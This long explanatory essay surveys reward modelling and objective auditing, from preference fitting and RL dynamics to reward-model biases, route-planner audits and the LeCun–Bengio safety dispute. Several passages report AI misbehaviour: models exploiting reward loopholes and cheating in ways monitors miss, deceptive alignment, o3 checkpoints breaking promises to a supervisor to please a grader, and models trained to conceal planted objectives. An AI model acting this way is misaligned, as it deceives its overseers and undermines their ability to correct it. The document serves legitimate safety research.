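1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

and fits the reward r to the choices.

The fitted reward can describe a preference that no rater has. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer blunt answers and 40% always prefer gentle ones. The fitted reward is then higher for blunt answers by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is a mild preference. If the base model writes both kinds equally often, tilting it with λ = 0.1 makes 98% of its answers blunt. Raters can also choose an answer for the wrong reason, such as picking the more confident one when they can't check a calculation, and r then gives confident answers a higher reward.

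An auditor can test a separate reward model because it will score any answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on raters' preferences without a separate reward model, so the raters' mistakes directly affect the next-token probabilities.

### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

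The reward in reinforcement learning is often short and easy to read, such as one point if all the unit tests pass. Optimizing it still changes traits that it doesn't measure. In the tilted distribution, as 1/λ increases, the average level of a trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that trait and the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, only correct answers earn a point, and the model sounds bossy in 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Tilting with λ = 0.5 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 88% and the share of bossy answers from 50% to 58%.

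*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average level of a trait changes under selection. In one simulation with a small table of possible actions, the researchers kept the reward function the same in every run and varied how the trait was related to the quality of the actions. Traits spread when they correlated positively with reward and declined when they correlated negatively, so the outcome could not be predicted from the reward function alone.

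With exact tilting, the share of bossy answers could never exceed 60%, which is their share among correct answers. Real training doesn't guarantee this limit, because a network that starts giving bossier answers to one prompt may also give bossier answers to others.

A faulty reward causes problems more directly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four environments with loopholes, including chances to tamper with the reward and grade their own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

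Developers can add an automated monitor and penalize the cheating it detects. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper's method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters and removes them after training. Ordinary training doesn't confine an unwanted part of the objective to known parameters. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, removing the parameters could prevent even cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

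### Goal misgeneralization and learned search

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is correct throughout training, which is called goal misgeneralization. One example is the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Another agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour the intended goal.

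*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a related result for a population of agents that people copy or discard according to their behaviour. In a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks, selection favours a policy of always doing the task, whatever objectives the agents started with. The same policy fails among people, who sometimes reward good conduct instead of finished tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the argument to motives and treats pursuing reward as one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training.

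When several motives earn the same reward, the outcome depends partly on what the model was like before training. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics that depend on this starting point. For a simple softmax choice between two strategies, the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better one. With the same reward advantage, the expected update is initially about 250 times smaller for a strategy the model uses once in 1,000 attempts than for one it uses half the time.

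In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues described how training, which searches for parameters, could find a network that itself searches, comparing possible outputs or plans by an objective represented inside the network. They argued that training on varied tasks makes such a network, which they call a mesa-optimizer, more likely, because one general search procedure can be simpler than many special rules. The internal objective could differ from the reward and still produce the same behaviour in training. In the case that worries them most, deceptive alignment, the network has a long-term goal, recognizes that training could change that goal, and behaves well until the threat of modification has passed.

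Researchers have repeatedly produced goal misgeneralization in small agents, but the evidence for learned search is more indirect. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent networks to forage for food without building in a planner. The networks remembered food patches and developed what the researchers call implicit planning, which was detectable only with analysis tools from neuroscience. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activations often represented candidate rhyming words before the model began a line of verse. This anticipation need not involve search, because the best possible next-token scores already include V, the value of what can follow. Neither study identified an objective inside the network that an auditor could read the way they could read a planner's cost function.

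### Measuring reward-seeking

A language model can learn to aim to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model behaves exactly like one that aims to do what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

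One method trains a model on synthetic documents, such as fake news articles and internal memos, that treat an invented fact as true. The first documents described the preferences of only one party. This failed because models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. For example, a model trained to believe that EU law required a certain coding style inferred that OpenAI's leadership must want it too.

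The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers feature f and that, say, users prefer its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's outputs show f, the gap is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f).

A positive gap means that the model's behavior favors the grader's preference. About 4,600 documents describe each party's preference. They describe only what the party wants and never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no example to imitate.

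Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints saved during one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three grew during training. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and a test about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other tests that the researchers examined closely.

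They then tested a more important choice. In the promise test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
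| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks barely changed its behaviour. When it learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept most of its promises. The late checkpoint seems to have already been acting as if finished tasks were what counted. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

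To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it put the grader slightly ahead for the version trained to please users, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

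These checks make it likely that the method measures something real, but the rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) attempted a replication by comparing checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could also occur because the documents failed to change the model's beliefs in a usable way, and they had needed many revisions to get reliable results themselves.

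### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

More varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization. For example, if the coin moved around the level, "run right" would no longer earn as much reward as "get the coin". But "find out what the grader rewards and do that" earns a high reward in every new environment too. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a broader range of training tasks would remove reward-seeking.

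Variety may even encourage it. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Training in many environments could make a model more likely to reason about the grader than to use tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose each environment has its own trick, and the model is initially 1,000 times as likely to use it as to reason about the grader. Both always succeed, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever succeeds. After 20 rounds in one environment, the trick is still 1,000 times as likely, because both weights have grown equally. If the 20 rounds are split evenly across ten environments, the weight of each trick doubles only twice, while the weight of reasoning about the grader still doubles 20 times. Reasoning about the grader is then about 260 times as likely as any one trick.

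In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough, and the required diversity follows a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. The calculation above assumes that success in one environment strengthens the same reasoning in all the others. Real models may share less between environments. They may also learn other strategies that work everywhere, including the intended one, which is to read the user's request carefully and carry it out.

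Arguments about which traits spread in training are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for testing these arguments by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

### Audits of planted objectives

Auditors of an ordinary model cannot check their findings against a known objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made this check possible in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a hidden objective into a model and asking teams to find it.

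"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes a model first trained on synthetic documents about 52 invented errors in reward models, such as a tendency to give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and, finally, to conceal its objective when questioned. The model also exploited the other five errors, which had appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, as well as the 47 specific behaviors.

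Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searches of the training data, prompts to get around the model's concealment, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

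Only one team was in the restricted group, so the effect of access can't be separated from that of skill or luck. The planted objective was also unusually easy to find in the data, because thousands of documents plainly described the invented errors. An objective that emerged from reinforcement learning would leave no such description.

Marks and colleagues later compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing what the model had been trained to conceal. One technique used a language model's ability to write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. The concealment training had covered only the assistant's side, so the model revealed the errors when it wrote as the user.

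*AuditBench* extended this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties. Its automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator find more. Behaviours planted with synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted with examples, so the 2025 exercise may have been easier than a typical audit. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that *AuditBench* showed production auditing systems largely fail on models hardened against them.

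The first two rewards Rosu and Wang used to train automated auditors were misspecified. They first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying a behaviour planted in the target's instructions. The auditors learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, provided that some targets had no hidden behaviour.

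| | Small auditor (Haiku 4.5) after training | Larger model (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the test situations | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms. It mostly ran controlled experiments, changing one feature of a situation at a time, and did not press the target for a confession. The skill carried over to *AuditBench* models, whose behaviours are in the weights. But researchers chose the behaviours of all these targets and can describe each one in a sentence, while an objective that arises by accident may have no such description.

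### Recovering a reward from a model

An auditor can also try to calculate what a model is optimizing. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π0(y | x)) + λ log Z(x),

where x is the prompt. DPO relies on this identity. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so developers can use the log-ratio in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit π directly. Used the other way round, the identity turns any model and its base model into an implied reward.

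Many different rewards fit the same model. Adding to the reward a number that depends only on the prompt changes Z(x) but none of the probabilities, so the implied reward can't show whether success on one prompt matters more than success on another. Doubling both r and λ also leaves the probabilities unchanged. An auditor who starts from a different base model gets a different reward, because any preference already in the base model is missing from the ratio.

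Dividing the reward among tokens introduces more freedom. Under the earlier formula r = q − V, an auditor can add any number c(s) to all the next-token scores after a text s without changing their probabilities. The implied reward for the next token then becomes

r(s, yₜ) + c(s) − c(s⊕yₜ).

Over a whole text, these additions cancel except for the first. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that changes of this form do not change which behaviour is best.

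In the earlier two-token example, the text AA had a reward of 2 and BA had a reward of 1, all given at the second token. An auditor who has only the model could use its log-probabilities as token rewards, which fit its behaviour just as well. AA's total reward is still 1 higher than BA's, but 0.43 of the difference now appears at the first token and 0.57 at the second. The auditor can't tell from this calculation which token the designer meant to reward.

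The log-probabilities give A a higher first-token reward than B, mostly because it can lead to AA. If a new rule forbids AA, a system that samples according to the original reward will start with A only 16% of the time. An auditor who took the first-token rewards as the worth of each token would still expect the system to start with A.

Even the total reward for a text can't be calculated for a new prompt without running the model on that prompt, because it is the model's log-probability in another form. To predict behaviour without running the model, an auditor needs a simpler description that fits the known cases, and several may fit. For example, on tasks where the grader rewards honesty, "prefers honesty" and "prefers whatever the grader rewards" can fit a model equally well. In the promise test, a large difference between them appeared only after the researchers changed the model's beliefs.

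A reward computed from a language model's probabilities also includes any mistakes that training left in them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compared such rewards with those from an explicit reward model of nearly the same design, trained on the same data. The implicit rewards depended more on superficial features of the wording and were less accurate when the wording changed.

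### What stated reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes state an objective in it. In one test, a late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number but also given stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In the promise test, one copy recalled that OpenAI's leadership considered a broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked these transcripts for their clarity, but unlike a table of probabilities, the transcripts connect an action to a reason.

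The absence of reasoning about graders is much weaker evidence than its presence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts had the action without the reasoning. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour instead because, they say, written reasoning often doesn't match the action that follows.

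A model can also give a bad reason for good behaviour. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought the situation was a test and expected the test's graders to reward loyalty to users. Its choice alone would have looked like evidence against reward-seeking.

A model's internal activations can reveal some of what its text leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Awareness alone doesn't show what a model is trying to achieve. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

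Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less informative. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can earn the same reward by cheating without mentioning it, just as it can learn to evade a monitor of its actions.

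## Checking an objective that is written down for inference

An auditor who has a planner's cost function can evaluate it on any route, including routes the planner would never output. The auditor can also change a weight and run the planner again without retraining. Both allow checks that a finished language model doesn't. But every check also needs information from outside the cost function, such as knowledge of which roads are dangerous.

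### Auditing a route plan

Suppose a delivery planner minimizes

energy = minutes + 2 × litres of fuel + 0.1 × crossings.

A crossing is a turn across oncoming traffic, and the company uses the number of crossings to measure danger. Three routes are available.

| Route | Minutes | Litres | Crossings | Energy as written | Energy with a safety weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 7 | 12 | 65.2 | 88 |
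| B | 58 | 6 | 3 | 70.3 | 76 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 0 | 80.0 | 80 |

The planner outputs A, which beats B by 5.1. A's energy consists of 50 for time, 14 for fuel and 1.2 for safety. The safety term could be small because the route is safe or because the weight is tiny, and the auditor has to check the raw count of 12 crossings to find out which. The weight is easier to judge as an exchange rate. At 0.1, the planner will add up to ten crossings to save one minute, a trade that a fleet manager would probably reject at once.

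The auditor can also remove one term at a time and solve again. The planner still outputs A when either the safety term or the fuel term is removed, so neither removal affects the choice. Removing the time term changes the output to C. A term with no effect isn't necessarily a mistake, since fuel may cost too little to matter here, so someone who knows which terms should matter has to interpret the results.

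Changing the safety weight in small steps shows that A wins below 0.67, B between 0.67 and 3.33, and C above 3.33. An auditor who only halved and doubled each weight would see the same winner each time and might conclude that the plan was robust.

Suppose the company's records show that the safety term used to give 20 points per crossing, so a weight of 0.1 made each crossing equivalent to two minutes. A later version counted crossings directly, and nobody adjusted the weight. Dai and Du warn that combining energies depends on their relative scales, and changing units can easily make those scales wrong.

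Setting the weight to 2 makes the planner choose route B. The van takes eight minutes longer, burns one litre less fuel and makes three crossings instead of twelve. The energy of the chosen route rises from 65.2 to 76, so a dashboard that tracked only total energy would show the correction as a decline in performance.

This fault is a misweighting. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a taxonomy by Pan and others that includes misweighting and two other types of error. The others are ontological errors, where the objective measures the wrong quantity, and scope errors, where it measures the right quantity over too small a range. For example, crossings might be a poor stand-in for accidents, or the company might count crossings only on main roads. Each term could then look reasonable, and the auditor would need accident records or a better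 map to find the error.

There is little evidence on how much a breakdown by term helps in practice. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote and revised reward functions for simulated robots. Giving the models feedback on each term did not clearly improve the robots' scores. The experiment didn't test whether the feedback exposed errors in the objective.

### Checks on hard constraints

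When a solver finds that a problem has no solution, it can often return a **conflict set**, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were dropped. In the earlier roster with three jobs and a limit of one job per worker, the conflict set contains both limits and the rule that every job must be done. In a problem with thousands of constraints, this narrows the search to a few lines, but it doesn't show which line is wrong. It also can't help when the wrong constraints have a solution, as when the manager limited A to one job instead of two and got a more expensive roster.

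A **vacuity test** looks for rules that hold only because they never apply. The rule "every van carrying medicine arrives by 18:00" holds automatically if nobody has marked any van as carrying medicine. An auditor replaces the deadline with an impossible one, such as a time before the vans leave. If the rule still holds, it isn't constraining anything. The same approach detects the contradictory hypotheses found in some Lean problems. It doesn't detect rules that apply too narrowly, such as one that applies to one van when it should apply to ten.

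An auditor can also **alter the specification deliberately** and see whether the result changes. In the roster problem, the intended limit is two jobs for each worker. Raising A's limit to three changes the solution, but raising B's limit to three doesn't, so the solver's answer is no evidence that B's limit is right. Labelled examples can rule out some alterations. If the manager marks "two jobs for A, one for B" as acceptable, a limit of one job for A must be wrong, because it forbids that roster. If no example rules out an alteration, the auditor can see what kind of example is missing.

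A **shadow price** is the rate at which the lowest achievable energy falls as a limit is loosened. Suppose the delivery company replaces its safety term with a limit of six crossings a day on average. The plan with the lowest energy then uses A one day in three and B on the others, for an average energy of 68. Raising the limit to seven would lower this to 67.33, so the shadow price is 0.67 minutes per crossing. A manager who would accept two extra minutes to avoid a crossing can conclude that the limit is too loose.

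A shadow price exists only for a constraint that has been written down, and it applies only to small changes in that constraint's limit. Below three crossings, each further reduction in the limit adds 3.33 minutes. If the company must choose a single route, raising the limit from three to four saves no time, while raising it to twelve saves 6 minutes.

### Searching for high scores that look wrong

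A dispatcher can look at three routes, but nobody can read every text that a reward model might score highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a language model to find bad answers with high scores. When an answer scored above average under the reward model they were attacking, R₁, the language model earned

R₁(y) − k × R₂(y),

where R₂ is a second reward model and k was between 8 and 12. This favours answers that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores very low. An attack succeeded if the target gave the resulting answer a higher score than an ordinary one that the judges considered better. The table shows success rates according to human judges.

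| Target | Trained attack | Ordinary overoptimization | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

The attack's measured success depends on the judge. For the 70-billion-parameter target, a large language model acting as judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks, perhaps because it misjudged the same answers. The method also misses bad answers that both reward models score highly. The attack stopped working after two rounds of adding the answers it had found to the reward model's training data, but a different kind of search might still have found faults.

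Another check, which takes less work, is to write an absurd output by hand and score it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried this on a benchmark's rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk and crawl. Scripts that made it hop while facing backwards or rock in place scored about as well as the best trained policies. The paper's human raters had judged all nine of the highest-scoring trained policies unnatural.

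Some bad outputs don't look wrong. In the same paper, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see in a video. Human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks. These figures are rough because the raters were two of the paper's authors.

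### Distances between reward functions

An auditor may want to know whether two objectives, such as last month's and this month's, would lead to different behaviour. Training a policy on each and comparing the results takes a lot of compute, and it mixes errors in the reward with errors in training. Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work either, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and so does shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards.

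Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC distance in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC first replaces each reward r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

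*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that EPIC's formula evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible, such as a van jumping between towns. The paper proposes DARD, which accounts for which states can follow which. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Unlike EPIC, these distances also give upper and lower bounds on regret, which is the true reward lost by following the other objective, relative to the range of possible rewards. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance.

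Reward distances estimated from samples can be misleading. Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that differed only by shaping and therefore had a true distance of zero. They estimated 1.71 for a reward and its exact opposite, so the ranking was still right. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), EPIC also performs poorly when the sample covers few of the possible transitions.

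The choice of which routes to sample can also hide a serious error. For a single choice among routes there is no shaping to remove, so the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the two energies. Over routes A, B and C, the distance between the original and corrected energies is 0.87. Adding a fourth route, with 120 minutes, 12 litres and 6 crossings, reduces the distance to 0.13 because that route is far worse than the others under both energies, but the two planners still choose different routes.

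Measuring a distance also requires a second objective to compare with, and the intended one is usually unavailable. Even a benchmark's own reward may be a poor reference. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the EPIC distance between a generated reward and the benchmark's reward had almost no correlation with the trained robots' scores.

### The written objective as evidence

A designer usually checks that an objective works in the situations they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. If w̃ is the written set of weights and w is a candidate for the intended set, then

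P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The vector φ̃ contains the average features, such as minutes and crossings, of the behaviour that the written weights produce in the designer's test environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights, and P(w) is the prior. Z(w) takes a lot of computation because it adds up the same exponential over every set of weights the designer could have written.

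Suppose the delivery company tested its planner only in a district where every route had 12 crossings. Every safety weight would have produced the same routes there, so the tests provide no evidence about the right weight. If weights of 0.1, 2 and 5 were equally likely before the tests, they are still equally likely afterwards. A cautious planner could choose the route with the lowest worst-case energy across these weights. That energy is 124 for A, 85 for B and 80 for C, so the planner would output C, although the manager wanted B.

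This kind of caution depends on the scale's zero point. If the planner instead measures crossings relative to the 12 in the tests, avoiding a crossing counts as a gain, and in the worst case the gain is small, so the planner returns to A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that the zero point matters, and in their preliminary tests, using the average from the training environment worked best.

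"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target. The designer's map had dirt and grass, but the test map also contained lava, which the reward didn't mention. Robots that followed the reward literally often drove through the lava. Robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned cautiously mostly avoided it, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The method was less reliable when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had never seen lava.

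Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method can also fail if the prior excludes anything close to the intended reward. Their version assumes the written and intended rewards are weighted sums of features, while *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows more general intended rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment, which is often easier than writing one that works everywhere, and combines these rewards as evidence about the intended reward.

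The most useful result for an auditor may be the list of weights that the tests didn't determine. Someone can then ask the manager how many minutes a crossing is worth, without building a cautious planner.

### When the objective is a neural network

The route audit was easy because each term had a name. A learned reward model is also separate from the language model, but it uses millions or billions of parameters to compute a single score, and auditors can't tell what it rewards by reading them. They mostly study it by choosing inputs and comparing scores.

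In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models, with vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, and some models gave very low scores to words for groups such as Black people and Jews. The researchers suggest these low scores could be a side effect of training against harmful text. Exhaustive search is feasible only for very short answers.

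Some of these preferences come from the language model that the reward model is built on. When the same developer trained reward models on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in the probabilities of the original Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training, so an auditor who read only the preference data would miss it.

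Another method compares answers that differ in one respect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used it to test five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them by an average of 22.6%. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalized them so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When a user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model could answer correctly on its own, the models scored agreement with the user highest in 24% to 63% of cases.

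Fein and colleagues then tried something close to removing a term. They subtracted the average internal activations for concise correct answers from those for long ones to get a direction that represents length. Removing each answer's component along that direction before the model computed its score reduced the length bias with little loss of general accuracy. In a test that chose the best of 64 answers, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The same method didn't work for agreement with users, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

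These methods test for biases that somebody already suspects. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style-related biases chosen in advance, including length and the number of paragraphs, and *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that methods for editing reward models usually need the bias named beforehand. Researchers have started to automate the discovery of biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, tested them by altering the answers, and found six likely biases, including one towards prestigious-sounding language.

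*UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches preference data for simple features that predict which answer is preferred. The program rediscovered known preferences for longer answers and apologetic refusals, although nobody had specified them in advance. In one part of the data, it tested 95 candidate features and found none that were significant. That could mean that this part of the data had no predictive feature to find, or that the program had no way to express it.

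### One energy, several routes

A system can produce an unintended output even when its energy is correct. With a safety weight of 2, route B has the lowest energy of the three, but the rest of the system can still lead to a different choice.

| System using the corrected energy | Output |
|---|---|
| Exact search with an accurate map | B |
| Map omits seven of A's crossings | A |
| Search stops before it generates B | C |
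| Base model gives A 98%, B 1% and C 1%; λ = 10 | A, 95% of the time |
| Same base model; λ = 1 | B, 98% of the time |

An auditor who reads only the energy would give all five systems the same result. In the last two, a lower temperature helps because the energy is right. If the reward is wrong, lowering the temperature λ increases the effect of the error, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that this effect grows exponentially as λ falls. In guided image generators, the sampler can also overshoot a correct reward.

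A reward model can pass a controlled test and still favour the wrong outputs in use. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested four reward models on answers to 1,000 prompts, written with and without the keyword "AI". On average, the models gave lower scores to the answers that contained the keyword. But when they scored candidates during best-of-N sampling, they gave higher average scores to those with the keyword. These candidates may have been better in other respects, so that selecting for quality also selected for the keyword. A reward model therefore needs testing on candidates from the language model it will be used with.

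### Checking a language model reranked by a reward

Many of these checks also work on best-of-N sampling from a language model. If the reward is a sum of several scores, such as one for quality and one for safety, an auditor can compare the winning answer and the runner-up on each score. The auditor can also remove or reweight a score and rank the saved answers again without generating new text. A single learned score can't be split this way, but the auditor can still test it with pairs of answers that differ in one respect.

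An auditor can also usefully search for bad answers with high scores, but these matter only to the extent that the language model is likely to produce them. Best-of-16 makes an answer at most 16 times as probable, so an absurd answer that the model writes once in a million attempts remains very rare. To compare two rewards, the auditor can correlate their scores among answers to the same prompt, since differences between prompts don't affect which answer is selected.

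The solver checks apply here only if the system has hard filters, such as a length limit or a ban on certain content. If every candidate fails, the auditor can identify which filters conflict on those candidates, but that doesn't prove that no acceptable answer exists. The difference in reward between the best rejected candidate and the best accepted one shows how much the filters reduce the reward on that prompt, much like a shadow price.

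Checking the reward can't fix errors that appear in every candidate answer the language model generates. If a model repeats a misconception in 90% of its answers, all four answers in a best-of-4 system will contain it 66% of the time, and in those cases even a perfect reward can't select an answer without it. Comparing the selected answers with randomly chosen candidates shows how the reward changes the output. Errors that are just as common in the random candidates come from the language model, and finding their cause requires the harder methods for auditing objectives inside a trained network.

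## The dispute over which design is safer

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, disagree about how to make AI safe. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. LeCun replied that they should have goals and be unable to do anything except fulfil them. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes, Beren Millidge and Alex Turner had already objected to designs like LeCun's.

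### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

The blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply. The argument runs as follows:

1. Language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.
2. A system can instead produce every output by optimizing an explicit objective.
3. Designers can include safety guardrails in that objective.
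4. By construction, the system must then pursue its goal and obey the guardrails.

LeCun described an architecture for this in a 2022 position paper. An actor proposes a sequence of actions and adjusts it to lower the total cost of the states that a world model predicts:

total cost = sum of IC(s) + TC(s) over the predicted states s.

IC is the intrinsic cost, which stays fixed while the rest of the system learns. TC is the trainable critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, including beyond the planner's horizon. For example, if an empty battery has a high intrinsic cost, the critic might learn to assign a high cost to being far from a charger with 10% charge left. A guardrail would be another term in the intrinsic cost. The actor can learn to imitate the results of its own searches, so the design also includes amortized optimization.

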